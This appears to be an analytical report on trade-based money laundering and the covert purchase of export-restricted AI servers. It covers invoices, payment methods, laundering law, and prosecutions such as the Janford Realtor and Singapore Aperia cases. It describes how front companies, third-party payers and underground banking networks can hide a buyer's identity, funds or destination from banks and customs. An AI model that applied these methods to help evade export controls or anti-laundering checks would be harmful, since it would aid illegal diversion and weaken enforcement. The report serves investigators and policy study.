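# Trade-based money laundering and false invoicing in purchases of AI computing hardware

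## How traded goods are paid for, and how trade can hide money

Trade-based money laundering uses the buying and selling of goods to disguise criminal money or move its value. For example, two companies in different countries can agree on an invoice far above what the goods are worth. When the buyer pays it, the excess crosses the border looking like payment for merchandise. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, published its first study of the practice in 2006. When FATF launched a later study, its president named trade as one of three historic routes for dirty money, along with bank transfers and cash couriers (Pleyer, 2020, *Remarks at the launch of the FATF-Egmont Group Report*).

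The same invoices, carriers and bank transfers also serve covert buyers, meaning people, companies or states that want computing hardware without the authorities learning that they have it. AI computing hardware attracts such buyers because US export rules restrict who may have it. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and added a new one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new requirement does not apply to qualifying users with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent. The US government said it added the five countries because of diversion, which means sending goods to a user or country other than the declared one. A covert buyer still needs a seller, a carrier, a customs broker and a bank,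 and all of them keep records.

### An ordinary sale of AI servers

The basic product is the accelerator, a chip built for the calculations that AI training and use require. Nvidia's H200 is one, and AMD's MI325 has similar capabilities, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Manufacturers mount several accelerators, commonly eight, on a circuit board called a baseboard. The baseboard goes into a server, a complete computer with its own processors, memory, power supplies and cooling. Network switches pass data between servers so that hundreds of them can work on one job. A January 2026 Reuters story, published in The Standard as *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*, put the price of an H200 at about $27,000. At that price, eight cost roughly $216,000, excluding the rest of the server.

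In an invented but ordinary purchase, a data-centre company in Norway orders 32 servers, containing 256 accelerators in total, from a reseller in the Netherlands. The accelerators alone are worth nearly $7 million. The reseller orders the same servers from a server builder in Taiwan, which gets its baseboards from the chip maker.

The chip maker is not a party to the Norwegian sale, but it can stop it. In November 2026 Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and Dell and Supermicro told their customers there that they would not be supplied, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *现金流警报！英伟达供应链遇资金压力* (2026) reported that even orders Nvidia had already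 approved had to go through a second trade-compliance review, which often lasted eight weeks or more. Customers had to have an independent accounting firm confirm that neither their money nor their corporate structure had links to mainland Chinese companies. If that account is right, the chip maker may know more about a buyer than the buyer's bank does.

A signed contract doesn't necessarily settle the price either. The British trading firm XTX Markets agreed to buy servers from Dell for a fixed $549 million and paid another $5 million to make the price certain. Shortly before delivery, Dell asked for at least $62 million to $70 million more, according to court papers described in AI前线's *AI服务器临交付暴涨45%，台积电收紧账期要现款* (2026). Other customers received increases of 25%, 30% or 45%. In this market, investigators therefore can't treat an invoice well above the contract price as suspicious by itself.

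When the 32 servers are ready, a freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport) collects them in Taiwan and books a flight to Oslo. A customs broker prepares the customs declarations, though one firm sometimes does both jobs. The servers never pass through the Netherlands, but the invoice comes from a Dutch company and the money goes to a Dutch bank account. Even in this common and innocent arrangement, the goods and the payment take different routes.

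### What each document records

Three documents describe the goods, and a fourth record describes the money.

| Record | What it contains | Who ordinarily sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial invoice | Seller, buyer, description of the goods, tariff code, price | Seller, buyer, forwarder, broker, customs; banks only under some payment methods |
| Bill of lading, or air waybill for air freight | Shipper, consignee (the party due to receive the goods), packages, weight, terms of carriage | Carrier, forwarder, consignee, broker, customs; banks only under some payment methods |
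| Customs declaration | Tariff code, declared value, quantity or weight, country of origin or destination, consignee | Broker, importer or exporter, customs |
| Payment message | Payer, payee, their accounts and banks, amount, sometimes an invoice number | The banks along the route |

A commercial invoice has no standard format, but it must identify the parties, the goods and the goods' code under the Harmonized System, the international numbering scheme for classifying traded products (FATF and Egmont Group, *Trade-Based Money Laundering*, 2020). The carrier issues a bill of lading, which is a receipt for the cargo, evidence of the contract of carriage, and a document of title that gives its lawful holder title to the goods. An air waybill is also a receipt and evidence of the contract, but it does not give title, which matters for one of the payment methods below.

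These papers are less independent than they look. The seller writes the invoice, the forwarder and the broker mostly take their description of the goods from it, and the carrier accepts closed crates. A false description on the invoice can therefore reappear on the waybill and the declaration even if no one else lied.

Freight forwarders and customs brokers see more of the paperwork than anyone else in a trade, but most countries place no anti-money-laundering obligations on them. Both handle the invoice and the transport document together, and brokers also check tariff codes, valuations and licences as part of their ordinary work. FATF and the Egmont Group treat scattered data as one of the main obstacles to detection, because no single participant holds everything needed to recognise a scheme. In the Norwegian example, Taiwanese customs has the export declaration, Norwegian customs has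 the import declaration, and the banks have a record of a transfer between two companies in Europe.

### Four ways to pay

For a seller, "any sale is a gift until payment is received", in the words of the US Commerce Department's handbook for exporters, International Trade Administration's *The Trade Finance Guide* (2022). The buyer has the opposite worry, that money sent before the goods arrive is a donation. The main payment methods divide this risk differently, and in doing so they also decide how much a bank learns about the sale. (There is another method, consignment, under which the seller waits for payment until a distributor has resold the goods.)

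Banks see the most documents when the buyer pays by letter of credit. The Norwegian company applies to its bank, which assesses the company's creditworthiness and promises to pay the reseller once specified documents arrive. The Norwegian bank sends that promise to the reseller's bank. After the reseller hands over the goods for transport, it or the forwarder presents the invoice, the transport document and anything else the credit requires to the reseller's bank, which compares them with the terms and collects the money from the Norwegian bank. The Norwegian bank debits its customer and releases the documents, which the customer uses to claim the servers and clear them through customs.

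When a buyer pays by letter of credit, staff at two banks may read the invoice, but nobody at either bank sees the servers. According to the International Trade Administration, the banks deal only in documents, and their duty to pay depends only on whether those documents match the terms of the credit. The credit is a separate contract from the sale, and a false but consistent set of documents can satisfy it. It does leave investigators a file of names, dates and descriptions that they can later check against the facts.

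Documentary collection is similar but gives the banks less to do. The seller ships first and gives the documents to its bank, which sends them to the buyer's bank. The buyer's bank releases them when the buyer pays or signs a promise to pay on a later date. Neither bank verifies the documents or guarantees payment. The method works when the buyer cannot collect the cargo without the documents, as with an ocean bill of lading. With air freight, the buyer can often take the goods without paying or receiving any documents from the bank, so the International Trade Administration advises against using documentary collection for air shipments. Servers are valuable for their weight and commonly travel by air, so this method is probably rare in the AI hardware trade.

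Under open account, the seller ships and delivers the goods before payment is due, typically 30, 60 or 90 days later. Buyers like these terms because they can use or resell the goods before paying, and sellers agree to them to avoid losing the sale to a competitor who would. The seller sends the documents straight to the buyer, and the bank receives only an instruction to transfer money.

*Trade Finance Principles* (2019) is the standard account of what a bank can check when companies trade on open account. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, wrote it with the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and BAFT, a trade association for banks involved in trade finance. According to this guidance, the bank handles only a "clean" payment, which has no trade documents attached, or a netting payment, which settles the balance of several debts at once. The bank generally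 will not know the reason for the transfer and can do little beyond its standard laundering and sanctions checks. It is in a somewhat better position if it also lends money against the trade, because a lender has grounds to ask what it is financing.

Open account is also the normal way to trade. FATF and Egmont Group, citing the Wolfsberg Group, say it accounts for about 80% of the international trade that financial institutions process. Sanchon's *Market dynamics remain unchanged* also gives 80%, in connection with an industry brief of May 2026, but as a share of all global trade. Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT themselves say only that it is a majority, so the 80% is best read as a round industry estimate. Whatever the exact share, heavier regulation of open account would almost certainly affect most of the world's trade, and FATF and Egmont Group reject it as logistically and economically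 unviable.

With cash in advance, the buyer pays before the seller ships, usually by wire transfer. FATF and Egmont Group remark that an importer who routinely pays this way is likely to arouse suspicion because the terms are so unfavorable. For AI servers in late 2026, that indicator has lost most of its usefulness. 快科技 reported, without naming either company, that one server supplier told customers to pay 100% once Nvidia had approved the order, before it would put them on the shipping list, and that a manager at another described prepayments of 50%, 70% or 100% depending on the customer's finances. Scarcity is enough to explain these terms, since the International Trade Administration recommends cash in advance to sellers when a product is in heavy demand.

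The evidence on Nvidia's own payment terms is less clear. The Standard carried a report, citing two anonymous sources, that Nvidia wanted Chinese customers to pay in full up front for the H200, although it had sometimes accepted a deposit for earlier products. Nvidia then denied requiring upfront payment, in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026). In July 2026, however, Nvidia was offering revenue-sharing and credit support to AI cloud companies that could not otherwise afford its chips, according to *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November it wanted its cloud partners to collect prepayments from their own customers first, AI前线 reported.

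The 80% figure may therefore be a poor guide to how people pay for AI servers. But a bank still has little information when a buyer prepays by wire. It sees a payer, a payee and an amount, as it does with an open account payment, and there are no shipping documents on the day of the transfer because nothing has shipped.

### How trade hides money

FATF's 2006 study, *Trade-Based Money Laundering*, defines the practice as "disguising the proceeds of crime and moving value" through trade to make the money's illicit origin look legitimate. FATF published a best practices paper in 2008, and the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, a regional body modelled on FATF, produced an update in 2012.

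The current reference work is the December 2020 report by FATF and the Egmont Group, a forum for the national financial intelligence units that receive banks' suspicious activity reports. The report keeps the 2006 definition and adds a second possible purpose, financing criminals' activities. FATF published a supplement of risk indicators, *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2021), the following March. The 2020 report is based on questionnaires to authorities, financial intelligence units and private firms, and on cases they supplied. These sources are good evidence that a technique exists but weak evidence of how common it is, and the countries that replied struggled to give even an indicative value for their exposure. The report's discussion of electronics covers phones, laptops and other portable devices, so applying it to AI servers needs some justification.

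It groups the common techniques under four headings:

- Over- and under-invoicing: the parties misstate the price.
- Over- and under-shipment: they misstate the quantity, and in a phantom shipment no goods move at all.
- Multiple invoicing: they reuse the documents for one shipment to justify several payments.
- False description: they misstate the type or quality of the goods.

Many of these schemes involve third-party payment, in which someone other than the buyer or seller named on the invoice pays it. Third-party payment also occurs when every document is accurate. Launderers can combine techniques, for example by using one real shipment to establish a trading history that makes later invoices for goods that were never shipped look legitimate.

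### Goods to move money, and money to obtain goods

Launderers use trade because paying for goods lets them move money. FATF and the Egmont Group use this aim to distinguish trade-based money laundering from offences such as smuggling. In one of their cases, a network that France, Belgium and the Netherlands began investigating in 2016 bought potatoes and onions in the Netherlands and Germany and exported them to companies in North Africa. Those companies then followed instructions to pay their invoices into bank accounts that drug traffickers controlled. Investigators suspected the network of laundering about €400 million in about four years. The network shipped real food, but any other saleable food would have served the same purpose. In other schemes the goods are second-hand textiles of almost no value, which the recipients dump on arrival.

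Unlike a launderer, who trades goods to move money, a covert buyer of AI hardware needs the goods themselves and cannot discard the cargo. Such a buyer can overpay by a third and still succeed, as long as working servers arrive. If the servers are stuck in a customs warehouse, the purchase has failed even if the payment went through smoothly.

Covert purchases of AI hardware leave different signs to detect than money laundering does. Launderers can choose their merchandise, and they favour goods that have wide price margins, travel long shipping routes and are hard for customs officers to examine. A covert buyer needs one of the few suitable products, which come from a small number of makers, at least one of which screens its customers. Launderers who falsify prices or quantities also generally need an accomplice on the other side of the trade, while a covert buyer may be dealing with an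 honest seller that asks its own questions and could lose its licences.

However, the covert buyer's money may be legitimate. Many anti-laundering controls look for criminal proceeds, and a company's capital or a state's budget may not come from crime. FATF and the Egmont Group describe a similar problem in terrorist financing, where funds can come from lawful sources, which makes detection harder. They mention in a footnote a suggested sub-category for terrorist groups' procurement of equipment such as vehicles and drones, which is about as close as their scheme comes to a covert purchase of servers.

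Such a buyer may need to hide the source of the funds, the identity of the people behind the purchase, and the nature of the goods. The payer's bank is best placed to know the source of the funds, though Nvidia, a manufacturer, has also asked about it by demanding accountants' confirmations. The name on the invoice may belong to a front company, whose stated business conceals the person or purpose it acts for. The US rule on the five added countries depends on where a user's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which an invoice does not normally record. The nature of the goods appears in the invoice description and the tariff code, which customs officers see on every declaration but banks often never see.

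Trade can also hide the destination of the hardware, including the end user, the party that will operate it. A buyer with lawful money, a genuine company and an accurate invoice may have only the destination to conceal. Ordinary paperwork also gives the least information about this, because the transport document and the import declaration record the servers' journey only as far as the consignee in the declared country.

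## When a covert hardware purchase counts as money laundering

A covert hardware purchase is not necessarily money laundering, even if the buyer uses a front company, sends the money through three countries and lies about where the servers are going. The buyer is trying to get servers rather than move money. Laundering offences also normally depend on an earlier crime that produced the money, and there may be no such crime if the money came from a legal source.

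Whether a purchase counts as money laundering matters to investigators because banks' reporting duties partly depend on it. Under FATF's Recommendation 20, countries should at minimum require banks to report funds they suspect are the proceeds of crime or linked to terrorist financing. National rules can go further, for example by requiring reports of suspected export violations. In a country that applies only the minimum, a bank that notices an odd payment for servers may have no legal duty to report it.

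Three bodies of law partly close this gap. US law makes it a crime to send even legally obtained money across the border to pay for certain offences. Prosecutors in Singapore treat the servers themselves as criminal property. Rules against financing weapons of mass destruction apply to some buyers regardless of where their money comes from.

### The ordinary offence

The main US laundering offence is section 1956 of Title 18 of the US Code. For the basic offence, prosecutors must prove that someone carried out a financial transaction with money that actually came from a crime on a long statutory list. The person must also have known that the money came from some felony, though not necessarily which one, and acted for one of several purposes. These include hiding the money's source or owner and paying for more of the listed crimes. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a fine of $500,000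 or twice the value of the property, whichever is greater.

"Proceeds" includes gross receipts under a definition Congress added in 2009, so a smuggler who buys servers for $6 million and sells them for $7 million has $7 million in proceeds. The Supreme Court had previously held that the word often meant only profits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering*.

Concealment has a narrow meaning in money laundering law. In *Cuellar v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court considered the ban on moving criminal money across the border in order to conceal it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the ban applies only when concealment is a purpose of the movement, so hiding the money well during the journey is not enough. The hidden facts must also be about criminal proceeds. If the Norwegian company in the earlier example pays its $7 million from the lawful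 revenue of a secret parent, the basic offence doesn't apply, however well it hides the parent.

Money from a legal source may still become criminal proceeds, however. If a smuggler accepts that $7 million as the price of an illegal export, it arguably becomes the gross receipts of smuggling, and the smuggler can commit ordinary laundering by transferring it. Section 1956 also treats every transaction in a set of parallel or dependent transactions as involving proceeds if any one of them does and all are part of a single plan.

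### Sending clean money to pay for a crime

Section 1956 separately covers anyone who sends funds into or out of the United States "with the intent to promote the carrying on of specified unlawful activity", meaning a crime on the statutory list. This provision does not mention proceeds of crime, whereas the next clause, on cross-border transfers meant to conceal, expressly requires them. A sender who intends to promote a listed crime can therefore commit the offence with clean money.

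The list includes smuggling goods out of the United States and violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of many US sanctions. It also names a section of the Export Administration Act of 1979, but Congress repealed that section in 2018. As amended through 2022, the list does not name the Export Control Reform Act, under which prosecutors now bring export cases. Smuggling is probably the safer basis for a laundering charge, which may be one reason prosecutors add smuggling counts to export counts.

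The list also covers another country's smuggling and export-control crimes if the goods fall under the US Export Administration Regulations and at least part of the transaction takes place in the United States. A dollar payment for accelerators smuggled out of Malaysia in breach of Malaysian law could therefore support a US laundering charge.

The Janford Realtor case is the clearest example of laundering charges involving AI hardware. US authorities arrested four people in November 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that, from September 2023, the four conspired to export Nvidia accelerators to China through Malaysia and Thailand without licences. Two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned Janford Realtor, a Florida company that allegedly served as a front for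 buying the chips and never handled a real estate transaction. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied accelerators through an electronics company in Alabama.

Two of the alleged exports took 400 A100 accelerators to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. Prosecutors allege that the group received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China to fund the scheme.

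| Defendant | Export-control counts | Smuggling counts | Laundering counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hon Ning Ho | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Brian Raymond | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Cham Li | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Jing Chen | 2 | 1 | 1 |

(The export-control and laundering columns each include one conspiracy count per person.)

Ho and Raymond each face more laundering counts than export and smuggling counts combined. The Justice Department did not specify which part of the laundering statute each count rests on, but wires from China to fund an illegal export closely fit the promotion provision. That provision would apply even if the Chinese payers had earned the money honestly. If Janford then paid the Alabama company, that transfer was domestic, and prosecutors would have to show that it involved criminal proceeds. As of early December 2026, no plea, verdict or sentence appears to be public, so the laundering counts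 remain allegations.

US prosecutors can punish a diversion without a laundering charge. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A year later Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A laundering charge adds a focus on the payments and lets a court restrain a defendant's bank accounts before trial so that money is left to satisfy a judgment.

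The promotion provision can cover payments between two foreign countries if the dollars pass through US banks. In a case unrelated to Janford, Patrick Ho arranged a $500,000 wire from Hong Kong to a Ugandan charity chosen by Uganda's foreign minister. The wire went through US correspondent banks, which handle dollar payments for foreign banks. A jury convicted Ho of bribery and laundering offences but acquitted him on one laundering count, and he was sentenced to 36 months, according to Midpage's *United States v. Ho* (2020). An appeals court upheld the convictions. Low, Linehan and colleagues (2021), in *United States v. Ho*, took the ruling as further evidence of how far US laundering law extends to dollar transfers. The case resembles a covert hardware purchase in that the $500,000 was used to commit a crime and did not have to be the proceeds of an earlier one.

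Section 1956 applies abroad to a defendant who isn't a US citizen only if part of the conduct takes place in the United States and the funds exceed $10,000. An AI server order easily exceeds that amount, but a payment in another currency between two Asian banks may involve no conduct in the United States. Prosecutors must also bring the case in the right district. In *United States of America v. Jin Guanghua* (2025), the United States District Court for the District of Columbia allowed the conspiracy and sanctions-evasion charges to go ahead in Washington but not the substantive laundering charges. An investigator therefore needs to know who sent a payment, which banks handled it, and where they did so.

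### Servers as the proceeds of fraud

Prosecutors in Singapore accuse three officers of the Aperia group of companies of falsely telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). The alleged offence is fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

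Li Ming, who allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, faces similar charges over two communications with Super Micro in November 2023. Li allegedly claimed to be an employee and said the company would keep the servers and lease them to others. Li is also accused of helping someone get unauthorised access to another company's bank account. Police have not announced any charges against Li or the Aperia officers for breaking export controls.

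The first laundering charges in the case were conventional, in that the alleged laundering came after the fraud and involved what Aperia's executives had made from it. Police say that chief executive Alan Wei put about S$38 million in benefits from crime towards a house worth about S$55 million. They also say that benefits from crime went into the personal bank accounts of Wei, finance chief Jenny Lim and sales head Aaron Woon.

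On 13 November 2026 police extended the case to Aperia's alleged customers, charging Superphi, NJ Global Financial and Shi Bingzhe, who was Superphi's director and NJ Global's chief operating officer. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). They did so in 41 alleged transactions, about one a week, averaging 22 servers each. Superphi faces six counts and NJ Global 35, one for each transaction. Shi faces all 41 counts for allegedly consenting to the transactions.

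On this reasoning, the servers are benefits of a crime because Aperia obtained them by deceiving its suppliers. A company that acquires benefits of crime commits laundering if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this is what they are. Superphi and NJ Global could be guilty even if they paid the full market price out of lawful earnings, because the criminal property is what they received. The reasoning also doesn't depend on where the servers went afterwards.

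The mental element may also be easier to prove in Singapore than in the US. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that, according to police, Shi had "reasonable grounds to believe" the servers were benefits of Aperia's fraud. Under the basic US offence, the defendant must actually know that the property comes from a felony. In Singapore, it may be enough to show what a company was told about the servers and what it could see of Aperia's business.

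But the argument depends on Aperia having lied to Dell. If Aperia had told Dell that it meant to resell the servers, and Dell had sold them anyway, there would be no fraud and the servers would not be benefits of fraud. Singapore also investigated Megaspeed, a cloud computing company, as part of its inquiry into suspected false declarations. It found insufficient evidence to establish offences by the company's former chief executive, EconoTimes reported. No court has yet ruled on the 917 servers, and Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

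The investigation will be almost two years old by then. It began with 22 people and companies under suspicion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), and police have so far charged five people and six companies.

### Proliferation financing

Proliferation financing means providing money or financial services for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for the means of delivering them. FATF's working definition includes financing for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, when someone acquires them for an illegitimate purpose in breach of national or international law. Paying for a weapons laboratory's AI accelerators could therefore qualify.

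The binding standard, FATF's Recommendation 7, is narrower. It requires countries to freeze the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has listed in connection with weapons proliferation, and those lists have mainly concerned North Korea and Iran. A freeze applies regardless of where the money came from and largely regardless of what it would be used to buy. For example, a listed North Korean trading company may not use its frozen account to buy either servers or desks.

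US prosecutors can pursue such schemes under section 1956, the ordinary money laundering statute. The indictment in *United States of America v. Mun Chol Myong* describes a network of front companies that gave North Korea covert access to the US financial system. Prosecutors described the banking controls on North Korea as a defence against both money laundering and proliferation financing, but they brought the charges under section 1956.

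These rules probably do not cover AI hardware for other buyers. The argument that they do appears in the Janford case, where prosecutors allege that China seeks to use AI to design and test weapons of mass destruction. But a country's aims are weak evidence of what a particular buyer will do with 50 H200s. The same chips can train a commercial chatbot, and the Justice Department describes the H100 and H200 as having both civilian and military applications. A bank would need evidence connecting the purchase to a weapons programme or a listed name. It might find that evidence for a North Korean front company, but probably not for a Chinese AI company that appears on no UN list.

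### Four hypothetical buyers

Each buyer below wants the same 32 servers and uses a front company to conceal its identity. None is on a sanctions list. The last column assumes the bank has learned the relevant facts, which is often the hardest part.

| Buyer | Is the purchase laundering? | Does the bank have grounds to report? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal money, legal purchase | Yes, if the buyer knows where the money came from | Yes, even under FATF's minimum |
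| Clean money, banned export | In the US, yes, if funds cross its border to promote a listed crime | Yes in the US; uncertain where only proceeds count |
| Clean money, lie to the supplier | In Singapore, prosecutors treat later acquisition of the servers as laundering | Yes, once the bank handles money from reselling them |
| Clean money, no lie and no ban | No | Not on suspicion of laundering |

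Suppose first that a drug trafficker buys the servers with drug money and the sale itself breaks no rule. In the US, the secrecy would support a charge under the concealment version of the basic money laundering offence. Even without secrecy, section 1957 covers spending more than $10,000 of criminal proceeds through a bank. The bank has grounds to report the payment because of where the money came from, and it hardly matters that the money bought accelerators. Anti-laundering systems were built to find this kind of buyer, but it may be the least typical buyer of restricted AI hardware.

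When a buyer uses legally earned money to pay for a banned export, a bank's grounds for reporting the payment depend on the country and on whether the bank sends or receives the money. A US bank that learns an incoming wire will fund smuggling has reason to suspect a laundering offence. In a country where laundering must involve the proceeds of crime, the buyer's bank may have no grounds to report the outgoing payment, since the customer earned the money honestly. The smuggler's bank has stronger grounds, because the money it receives is payment for a crime.

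If the export needs no licence and the buyer's only offence is lying to the supplier about the end user, the money the buyer pays the supplier is still clean. If the buyer then resells the servers, the money from the resale can represent benefits of fraud, and a Singapore bank that knew about the lie would have grounds to report it. US prosecutors would have to show that the lie amounted to a crime listed in section 1956, most likely wire fraud, which the section includes by reference to racketeering offences. But the buyer makes the false statement to the supplier, so the bank will probably never see it unless the supplier tells someone.

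A company that buys hardware with lawfully obtained money, makes no false statements and needs no licence has not laundered money, even if it goes to great lengths to hide the purchase. It may want to keep a new data centre secret from competitors. US banks can have grounds to report a payment that has no apparent business or lawful purpose, but a company that runs servers has an obvious business purpose for buying them, even if it keeps the purchase secret.

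Fewer buyers fall into this lawful group since the US licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries took effect. Before then, a Malaysian company with no US parent might have been able to import the servers lawfully without a licence. If it now knowingly imports them without one and pays in dollars through a US bank, it risks both export and laundering charges, even though the payment looks the same to its bank as before.

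## Payments by third parties and purchases through front companies

A covert buyer of servers can have a third party pay the invoice or have a front company make the purchase. When a third party pays, the payer's name does not match the buyer's name on the invoice. A front company avoids this mismatch by ordering and paying under its own name, but it still has to get the money from the covert buyer.

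### How a stranger pays an invoice

Suppose the Norwegian data-centre company from the earlier example orders its 32 servers on open account, and a trading company in Hong Kong pays for them. The Dutch reseller arranges delivery and invoices the Norwegian company, which passes the invoice number and the reseller's account details to the trading company. The trading company tells its bank to transfer the money, the reseller's bank credits the reseller's account, and the reseller marks the invoice as paid.

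The Hong Kong bank sees a trading company making an ordinary payment to a computer reseller and has no reason to connect the payment to Norway. The reseller's bank sees money arrive from Hong Kong but doesn't have the invoice, so it doesn't know that the buyer is a different company. The Norwegian company's bank sees no payment for the servers, which is odd for a customer that has just acquired millions of dollars' worth of them, but banks don't look for missing payments. Only the reseller has both names, the buyer's on the invoice and the payer's on its bank statement.

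A reseller may not question a payment from a third party, because parent companies pay their subsidiaries' bills and leasing companies pay for equipment that their customers will use. FATF and Egmont Group found that banks generally know the risk, but that firms receiving these payments may not ask why an unknown company abroad has joined the deal. Auditors and accountants who come across such payments don't systematically report them.

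In one case described by FATF and the Egmont Group, New Zealand's financial intelligence unit received several suspicious activity reports about payments to local fruit exporters, even though the banks had invoices. Over 18 months, the exporters had received about US$1.5 million from accounts in Eastern Europe. These accounts belonged to companies in high-risk jurisdictions that were shells, with no real business of their own. The unit found that the exporters had shipped real fruit to a country in South-East Asia and that the transfers were payment for it. The exporters could not explain why companies with no known link to their customer were paying.

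The invoices the New Zealand banks held to justify the payments were for ceramic tiles supposedly sold to a company in Eastern Europe. They bore a manager's signature, but the exporter employed nobody by that name. The unit concluded that the shell companies were turning illicit funds, possibly tens of millions of dollars, into goods for resale in another country.

The tile invoices gave an Eastern European company a reason to pay a New Zealand one. They would have satisfied a bank that checked only whether the names and amounts matched the transfer. But fruit exporters don't normally sell tiles, and the export declarations would presumably have shown fruit going to Asia. A false invoice from a computer reseller would be harder for a bank to spot, since resellers sell many products to many countries.

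### Dollars from laundering networks

The payer in a third-party payment may be a professional launderer who needs to dispose of dollars. In a black market peso exchange, importers in Latin America who have trouble getting dollars buy them from a broker, who gets them from drug traffickers. FATF and Egmont Group describe a January 2020 US indictment involving electronics. Couriers allegedly gave drug cash to Colombian brokers in the United States, who put it into the banking system and transferred it to a merchant's business account. The merchant shipped consumer electronics of roughly equal value to importers, including some in Colombia. The Colombian importers paid the brokers in pesos, and the brokers passed the pesos to the traffickers.

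In this scheme, the electronics are exported without any payment crossing the border. The importer's bank records a local payment, and the exporter's bank records payments from unrelated third parties inside the United States. An investigator who compared the exporter's export declarations with its bank statements would find foreign sales but no payments from foreign customers.

Chinese laundering networks run a similar exchange, and they matter more for AI hardware because many of the covert buyers are in China. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, described these networks in an August advisory to banks. China limits its citizens to converting about $50,000 worth of renminbi a year, and Mexico restricts cash deposits in dollars. As a result, Mexican cartels struggle to deposit their dollars, while some Chinese citizens and businesses want more dollars than they can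 legally get.

The networks serve both groups through what US investigators call mirror transactions, which involve no cross-border wire transfers. A cartel hands over dollars in the United States, and the network's members in Mexico pay it nearly the same value in pesos. The network then sells the dollars to a Chinese customer, who transfers renminbi, including a large fee, between accounts in China. The customer gets the dollars in the United States, often after helpers have deposited the cash in accounts they opened for the purpose.

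A covert hardware buyer could in principle get its dollars this way, leaving no transfer from China for a bank to notice. Other signs would remain, such as cash deposits, cashier's cheques and transfers from people who say they are students or retired. The buyer's legal position would also get worse, because even a company that had earned its renminbi honestly would be paying for servers with drug money.

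It would also need a lot of dollars. In an indictment described by FinCEN, prosecutors allege that more than $50 million in drug proceeds passed between associates of the Sinaloa cartel and Chinese underground bankers in a four-year conspiracy. In the Texas case described below, a single order for accelerators came to $55.6 million. An order that large would probably strain most networks, though some are larger. FinCEN also cites a New York man who admitted organising a $653 million laundering conspiracy.

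### Surrogate shoppers and bought companies

Some networks pay for goods through surrogate shoppers (*daigou* in Chinese, roughly "buying on behalf of"), who buy in their own names for someone else. FATF and the Egmont Group describe students who bought phones and tablets with credit cards, which companies suspected of laundering drug money then paid off. The devices probably went to unofficial markets in Asia and the Middle East. According to FinCEN, some shoppers don't know who they are working for.

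Surrogate shopping works better for phones than for servers. In the Texas case, 60 baseboards cost $10.8 million, or $180,000 each, and the supplier's compliance staff wanted to know who would use them. Loose accelerators are easier for a surrogate shopper to buy. Agents in the same investigation valued 85 older A100s at $663,000, or $7,800 each. Larger orders instead go through a straw purchaser, a company that buys in its own name and passes the goods on.

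Launderers also buy into existing firms. According to FATF and the Egmont Group, they are more likely to do this when they trade in higher-value goods, because building a new supply chain for such goods is expensive and attracts scrutiny. They typically become silent partners in a business, sometimes one that is short of cash. They keep its existing customers and suppliers while slowly increasing the amount of criminal money going through it, and may not need to falsify any invoices.

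Such a firm would appeal to a covert hardware buyer because of its standing with suppliers and banks. Investigators can look for a change of owner followed by much larger orders. FATF and the Egmont Group also suggest looking for companies that suddenly move into an unrelated trade, such as an IT company that quickly became a distributor of bulk pharmaceuticals. Janford Realtor, the Florida property company described earlier, would have fitted that indicator, but an IT company that starts buying AI servers would not, because it hasn't changed trades.

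### Operation Gatekeeper

The best-documented purchase of AI hardware through a front company is the one at the centre of Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation that prosecutors made public on 8 December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, has admitted buying the hardware. Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan have pleaded not guilty, so the claims about them are allegations. Commerce Department agents swore the criminal complaints against Gong (O'Neill, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*) and Yuan (Fox, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*).

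Hsu founded his company, Hao Global, in November 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. It then began ordering accelerators while based in a vacant office suite. The Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025) reported that the US Attorney in Houston described the company as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources".

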